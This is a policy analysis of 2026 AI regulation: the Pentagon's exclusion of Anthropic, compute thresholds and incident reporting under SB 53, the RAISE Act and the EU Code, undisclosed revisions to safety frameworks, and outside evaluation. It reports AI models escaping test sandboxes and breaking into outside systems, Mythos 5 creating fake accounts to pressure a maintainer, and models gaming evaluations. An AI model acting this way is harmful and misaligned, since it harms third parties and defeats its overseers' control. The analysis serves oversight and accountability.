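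The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Department will need those versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also noted occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It feared models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

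This worry is reasonable because a commander can ignore a contract term in an emergency and argue about it later, while a trained refusal stops the work immediately. Testing would find frequent refusals but could miss one that occurs only in rare conditions. But other developers' models pose the same danger. Anthropic differed in stating its limits openly, so excluding it for those limits gives other vendors a reason to keep quiet about theirs.

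The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential. This finding is easier to accept for this exclusion than for the broader bans that Lin reviewed, because a military buyer could plausibly drop a supplier over such a term alone. However, it doesn't fit as well with the risk memo's complaints about the press. The majority also held that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the Department later considered and rejected the company's objections.

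### The dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects to the majority's use of a dictionary, arguing that Congress's own words describe a narrower threat.

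Henderson's reading seems better suited to AI. Under the majority's definitions, every trained refusal, even a refusal to help make a biological weapon, looks like manipulation that denies a function. The Department still has to show a national security risk, and no official has suggested labelling a company for refusing to help make such a weapon. But if motive is irrelevant, the definitions alone don't distinguish ordinary alignment training from an attack. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about which of their licence terms are safe.

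On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the exclusion keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to buy it.

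There is no sign in either case that Anthropic changed Claude's training in response. It kept its two bans and lost the customer. The pressure may have worked better on others, since Hegseth told Anthropic the Department had many vendors that had never raised such concerns. The pressure also affected Anthropic's private business. Before Lin first blocked the measures in March, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

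### Banning models by origin

A buyer can avoid arguments about a model's behaviour by setting conditions on its origin. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation is not yet binding. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using such models. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and proposed building up American open models to replace them.

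A model's origin is easier to check than its neutrality, at least when a contractor uses the model under its original name, but origin is a poor guide to behaviour. A ban on Chinese models would exclude Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1, but it could allow an American model that had learned censorship from R1's answers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a heavily retrained Chinese model still counts as Chinese, and contractors would need records of which weights each product they buy contains.

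A ban on Chinese models that covered only federal contract work could still affect private customers. A software company could keep a cheap Chinese model for those customers and run an American one for the government, but it would then have to write prompts, test safeguards and fix faults for both. A company with few private customers would probably find it cheaper to switch everyone to the American model, and its private customers would then get different refusals and political answers.

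## Mandatory safety frameworks and reports

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks and to report on new models and serious incidents. The central document is a safety framework, in which a company explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice expands these duties into ten commitments. A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in its own way. The American statutes are SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the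 New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Same as California |
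| Updated framework | To the AI Office within five business days | Published within 30 days, with a justification | Same as California |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

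New York is still preparing. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened a registration portal in November, and Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

### Which models count

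All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to identify the models they cover. A developer can calculate it from its training plan, before anyone knows what the model can do. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

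6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over it. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the estimate includes only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters can therefore have the same estimated compute as one that uses all of its 100 billion parameters.

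In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Officials in California and New York have no such discretion.

The two American statutes add the computing used in the "original training run" to whatever the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 8.5 × 10^25, so the model is exempt. If the developer later trains the same model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated model is covered, even though no single stage crossed the threshold.

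The wording is less clear when a large model writes training examples for a smaller one. The large model's own training does not seem to be part of the small model's "original training run", so a developer might be able to pass on much of a covered model's ability to an exempt one.

The threshold of 10^26 may already be too high. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released this year used less training compute than that. The compute total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). These models therefore fall below the threshold even when later training is counted, as the statutes require.

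Under the wording of SB 53, those Claude models are not "frontier models". Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer", because a company qualifies once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. "Most" does not rule out such a model, and one commenter in the same thread guesses that Mythos and Fable used more compute. But nearly all of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. For a smaller Claude model, Anthropic would not have to follow its framework, publish a report at release or report an incident, although the statute encourages voluntary incident reports.

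SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader, protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, regardless of size. But a company that trained all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, regardless of its revenue or how capable the models were.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute"). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called 10^26 a starting point. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

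The investor David Sacks objects that a bill with this threshold, which he says Anthropic wrote, would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A revenue test like California's would address much of this objection. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million only has to issue a basic report at release, report incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The statute's $1 million penalties do not apply to it.

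Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it because companies usually keep the figure secret. Capability tests are a better indicator of danger, but a developer can run them only once the model exists.

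Kaplan's article considers another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Companies could use it for voluntary limits on the pace of development. But reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's pretraining loss, so a legal threshold based on it would not account for the abilities a model gains later.

### From framework to release

A company needs a safety framework before releasing a covered model. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including danger thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. The company decides what to promise on each topic and faces a penalty if it doesn't comply with its own framework. This rewards vagueness, since a promise to "test for biological risk" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test and stop at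 a given score. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York's legislation requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them, which gives officials a better basis for challenging a paragraph without substance.

The next task is to define risk tiers, the levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Signatories to the Code must consider four risks for every model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide how much risk is acceptable.

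SB 53 covers fewer harms. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. The deaths in the chatbot lawsuits would not qualify because they happened one at a time.

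Under both systems, the developer sets the tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. No statute determines whether a rise of 15 percentage points is intolerable, and if the developer had set its tier at 20 points, the model would fall below it.

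The developer also chooses most of the evaluations. Article 55 requires standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, but SB 53 does not specify any tests. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully report that none were. Earlier drafts of New York's act included third-party audits, but legislators dropped them from the final version (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

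The team then writes its report on the model. Under the Code, the developer gives the AI Office a full report, including why it considers the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary. In California, the developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in a system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the original for five years. None of the three laws requires a regulator's approval before release, so people will often already be using a model when a regulator finds a weak argument in its report.

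The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In a large company, these might fall respectively to a board committee, the head of a model programme, a chief risk officer and internal auditors. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the roles helps only if the person monitoring a risk can delay a launch that the risk's owner wants.

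The American statutes do not specify such roles. SB 53 only requires the framework to cover internal governance. New York requires a large developer to register three contacts, one of whom must receive officials' questions, but this person need not have any authority over the model.

### Incidents, and a break-in that nobody had to report

After release, the team has to recognise reportable incidents. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days from discovery of a "critical safety incident", and New York allows 72 hours. New York's period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which discourages a long internal debate about whether it was one.

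In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributes this to reliance on the compute threshold.

The compute threshold was probably not the only obstacle. Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that definition, and New York's act contains the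 same one.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would fill the gap much better than a change in compute alone. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches also seems to cover the July break-in, though it is less certain that it applies to an unreleased model.

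### Models used only inside the company

Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and produce training data, sometimes long before any customer has access. A misaligned model used this way could tamper with safety research or the training of its successor. But SB 53 doesn't require a public release report for a model that stays inside the company. It requires one only when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and giving it to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count.

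The company must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. New York allows a different schedule only if its oversight office agrees. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

The duty to summarize assessments depends on which assessments a company chooses to make. Its framework must cover internal use, but a company that committed to only one short assessment a year would have little to put in its other summaries.

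The AI Act is ambiguous about whether its duties cover models used only internally. Those duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and the Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But the same passage says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information to disclose. The Code requires a description of how the provider uses a model, including in developing and overseeing other models. A company could satisfy that with a sentence about coding assistance. Charnock and colleagues propose more precise questions:

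- What share of internal computing goes to these models?
- How long do they work without human direction: seconds, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether the models can consistently fool its monitoring?

Numerical answers would let an official see, for example, that human review had fallen from 80% of changes to 30% in six months. Charnock and colleagues also include models sold to customers if the developer uses them for such sensitive work. This makes sense because a model that edits training code inside Anthropic has access that no customer gives it.

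Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Figures on a company's computing can reveal its strategy to rivals, and evidence that one company is automating its research may push others to hurry. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish rounded summaries and give regulators the details.

Some disclosure already happens voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Separately, the independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

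### How company policies became law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. According to Open Philanthropy, 16 companies signed commitments on frontier safety at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The frameworks rest on what their supporters call if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

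Legislators then wrote the companies' own safety frameworks into law. The opening findings of SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", and conclude that reporting should be mandatory because not every company reported adequately. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

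The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not specify how employers should comply. Employers created anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which spread until they seemed the natural way to comply. Judges then began to treat these procedures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without checking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that organisations help to create the law used to judge them.

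AI developers reached this point faster because legislators wrote the companies' own safety frameworks into the statute. A framework under SB 53 must also describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so officials can expect leading developers to do, among other things, what those developers have agreed to do. If none of them tests for a certain danger, a company that doesn't test for it either can claim to follow the consensus.

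Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 has companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while the state checks their claims. Experts are few, and they move between companies and government. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

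New York also weakened its act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who passed the amendment by March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also introduced the $500 million revenue test. These changes suited the companies, but the amendment doesn't show who asked for them, and consistency with California is also a plausible reason.

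Edelman's account seems right about where the standard came from. It is too early to tell whether officials will be as deferential as the judges Edelman studied. SB 53 gives them grounds to be less deferential, because a company must comply with its framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. For example, a developer might hold the safety review its framework requires, but only after fixing the launch date. A framework can therefore fail by promising too little or by having no effect on the work. Outsiders can read the promises and track how they change, but they can rarely observe the work.

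### What companies disclose when they revise a framework

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, or whether it was new. A change was "material" if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change, and classified each material change as announced, partially announced (the account mentions the commitment or its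 general type but not what happened to it) or silent.

This gives two versions of the "silent revision rate":

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic, for example, made 86 material changes when it revised its safety framework from version 2.2 to 3.0. In its account of the revision, it announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and omitted 27. The omission rate is 67% under the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as omissions, and 31% under the lenient measure, which doesn't.

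| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
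| Microsoft, first to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, companies failed to disclose 64% of 392 material changes under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. The other four pairs have no rate because they are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Longer accounts did not help much. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70% and itemised ones 61%, but with only eight revisions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of separate items in an account was a better guide. Microsoft used six items to cover 21 material changes, while OpenAI used 12 to cover 42 and disclosed more of them.

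The direction of the changes is more troubling, because 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Under the strict measure, companies left 70% of these changes undisclosed, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

However, the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. Both figures weight every change equally, so a new duty to publish a contact address would count as much as the loss of a limit on dangerous models.

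Some of the undisclosed changes were substantial. Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access, but its new version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this change. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Although its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened", the new version referred only to "historical rates", which gives outsiders much less to check.

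Zhu considers two explanations, structural secrecy and decoupling. Structural secrecy is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way specialised departments stop anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole. It fits the one third of changes that accounts describe only in general terms, because the people who write a changelog record the themes they had in mind and miss individual clauses. It does not explain why weakenings are less visible, a pattern that fits decoupling better. Zhu does not infer that the writers meant to hide anything, since they may be prouder of what they added.

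Zhu compared documents with other documents, so this finding is not direct evidence of decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, meaning a gap between an organization's formal policies and its practice. A company that deletes a promise it never kept, for example, narrows that gap.

### How far to trust the count

A Claude model did the first round of coding using a written codebook, and Zhu then individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results. When the same model repeated the work three times, its results were consistent with each other but often differed from Zhu's coding of partial announcements. Zhu re-examined every disputed case and had new copies of the model recode them without access to the earlier answers. These two steps moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, which lowers the lenient rate but does not change the strict one.

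Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected score like Fleiss' kappa), was 0.92 on what had happened to a commitment but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it. The second score is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably lower the headline figure only modestly.

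Zhu wrote the codebook, and no other human coded the documents independently. The models that coded the documents all came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Anthropic's rates are neither the best nor the worst, but only independent human coders could rule out a shared bias.

The rates also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether banks or drug companies disclose changes to their policies any better.

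### A list of changes

Existing law does not require companies to disclose each change. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a justification for a material modification, and the Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either duty with a few paragraphs on its general reasons. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

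Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require developers to list every material change to a commitment, and the direction of each change, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu would also accept a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. When Anthropic redlined a small revision, the redline showed all five material changes, but the accompanying written summaries left two undisclosed under the strict measure.

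A redline alone seems too weak for a major revision. It marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard, and the one Zhu traced left the direction of two of its five changes unclear. A list of changes with a redline attached would be better, because readers could find the important changes in the list and check the redline for omissions. This would take little work for a company that already knows what it changed.

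Anthropic's record shows the limits of letting companies decide how to disclose changes to their safety frameworks. It has published marked-up changes for five of the seven revisions to its main framework, but not for the largest. It also publishes a changelog for a separate compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outside readers cannot check the changelog against them. The EU's AI Office receives signatories' updated frameworks, so it can compare versions itself without waiting for a new duty on companies.

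### When weakening a commitment is reasonable

Some revisions reflect legitimate learning. Companies wrote the first frameworks with little experience of testing for catastrophic risks, and some of their methods have stopped working. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that had promised to rely on a test with these weaknesses should replace it. Zhu's method would still record a weakening if the new test were narrower in any respect, even if it gave better evidence.

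SB 53 itself requires a yearly review. Ziosi describes the dilemma behind it. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Flexible frameworks are one way to address this. If companies could never loosen a commitment, they would also have good reason to promise very little, and the most cautious early movers would be stuck with stricter rules than their rivals.

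This is a strong argument for allowing revisions, but it doesn't justify leaving them undisclosed. If a company learns that a safeguard is useless, it can publish the evidence so others can learn from it. Disclosure also helps outsiders tell whether a developer is learning or weakening its commitments. A developer that replaces a broken test with another test for the same danger is probably learning, but removing a limit shortly before its next model would have exceeded it needs more explanation.

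SB 53 makes the second case hard to catch in time. A developer faces a penalty for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, and it has 30 days to publish a modification. It could drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day, and publish the new text and its justification four weeks later. In its release report, the developer would have to summarise the steps it took under the framework, but not disclose that the framework had just changed. Requiring developers to publish a change before they rely on it would close this gap and still let them revise as often as they like.

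## Outside evaluation and audit

A developer that reviews its own safety framework both writes the commitments and decides whether it kept them. External evaluators can check some of this independently. They test models, review whether the company followed its own procedures, and investigate incidents.

| Job | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Queries; a version without safeguards; sometimes reasoning text or weights | What the model did under the test conditions | How it behaves elsewhere |
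| Compliance review | Internal records and interviews with staff | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether the promises were good enough |
| Incident investigation | Full logs, reasoning text, staff, and the same model to rerun | What happened, and the likely causes | Incidents that the logs missed |

### What evaluators need to see

An evaluator who can only send queries tests the model and its filters together, as a customer would use them. This can show that the product gives dangerous answers. To find out what the model could do if someone stole it or got past the filters, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. The reasoning text a model writes before it acts can help explain the action, but developers often give customers only a summary. An evaluator with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity for things its text leaves out.

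A test result is useful later only if people know which system it describes. Developers change system prompts, filters and even weights without changing a model's public name, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied the most detailed version label that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names, even those with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough configuration. Some of the changes may have been harmless, since new hardware also counts as a change, but an outsider cannot tell which. They suggest that providers issue cryptographic proof of what they are running, or that outsiders regularly send the same questions and watch for changes in the answers. A provider that knew the questions could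 defeat the second method.

Compliance reviews depend on internal records. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its model for biological-weapons risks before every release. A reviewer with the records can check when the test took place, which version the team tested and who approved the result, and might discover that the team ran the test two days after launch. The published framework would not show this, so a reviewer without internal emails and interviews can only compare one document with another. In its 2024 framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its main procedures.

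Incident investigators also need complete records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. A contractor's test environment was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization, to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

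Evaluators can also cause incidents. In July, the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)), though nobody was harmed in any of the runs.

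AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published on the same day in October. Neither was neutral, since AISI had built the unsafe test and Anthropic had built the model. But their interests differed, which makes the points they agree on more credible. AISI also reran the exercise in simulated copies, which it could do only because it still had access to the model.

### Who evaluates, who pays and who may publish

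AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Both are publicly funded and test models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Companies such as Irregular, a security firm, sell testing to developers. A developer that dislikes a paid evaluator's conclusions can hire a different evaluator next time.

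Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for early access, and a critical report could jeopardize future access. This gives evaluators a reason to soften their wording, though outsiders can't easily show that any of them has done so.

Developers also control much of what evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted METR's October 2026 report, and METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report. Some outside findings appear only in the developer's own documents. For example, METR's report on Mythos 5.2 is a section of Anthropic's system card, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable for a working attack or for details of unreleased products. It is harder to justify when a developer can also remove evidence that its safeguards failed, because readers cannot tell which of these a redaction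 hides.

The first obstacle for researchers who have no agreement with a developer is its terms of service, which usually forbid bypassing safeguards. Testing jailbreaks requires bypassing them, so the company can close the researcher's account and end the study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith. Some companies offer protection through bounty programmes, but the companies choose the participants and set the terms. OpenAI's 2025 bounty offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology questions and put all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

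Criminal law is a smaller but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who tests a jailbreak therefore seems fairly safe from prosecution, but someone who opens a new account after a ban, or reaches another user's data, is at greater risk. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue, and a study of political bias may not count as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 was written without a general defence for research in the public interest. Some tests, such as those involving illegal images, need explicit permission whatever the contract allows.

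### Mythos 5.1 and access by invitation

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. After lengthy talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that month, but Anthropic had already replaced it.

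British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes a worry that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models. More evidence for this followed within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

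A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed the link. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either the policy allowed sharing after an American review or officials applied it unevenly.

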